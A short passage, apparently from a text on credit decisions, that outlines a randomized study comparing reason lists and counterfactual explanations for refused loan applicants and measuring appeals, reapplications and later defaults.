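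A lender could run such a study by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive the usual list of reasons, a counterfactual, or both. It should record how many find an error in their data, how many contest the refusal, and how many reapply successfully, and then follow the new borrowers until they repay or default. If those who acted on a counterfactual default more often than other borrowers with the same score, the counterfactual helped them raise their scores without making them safer to lend to.
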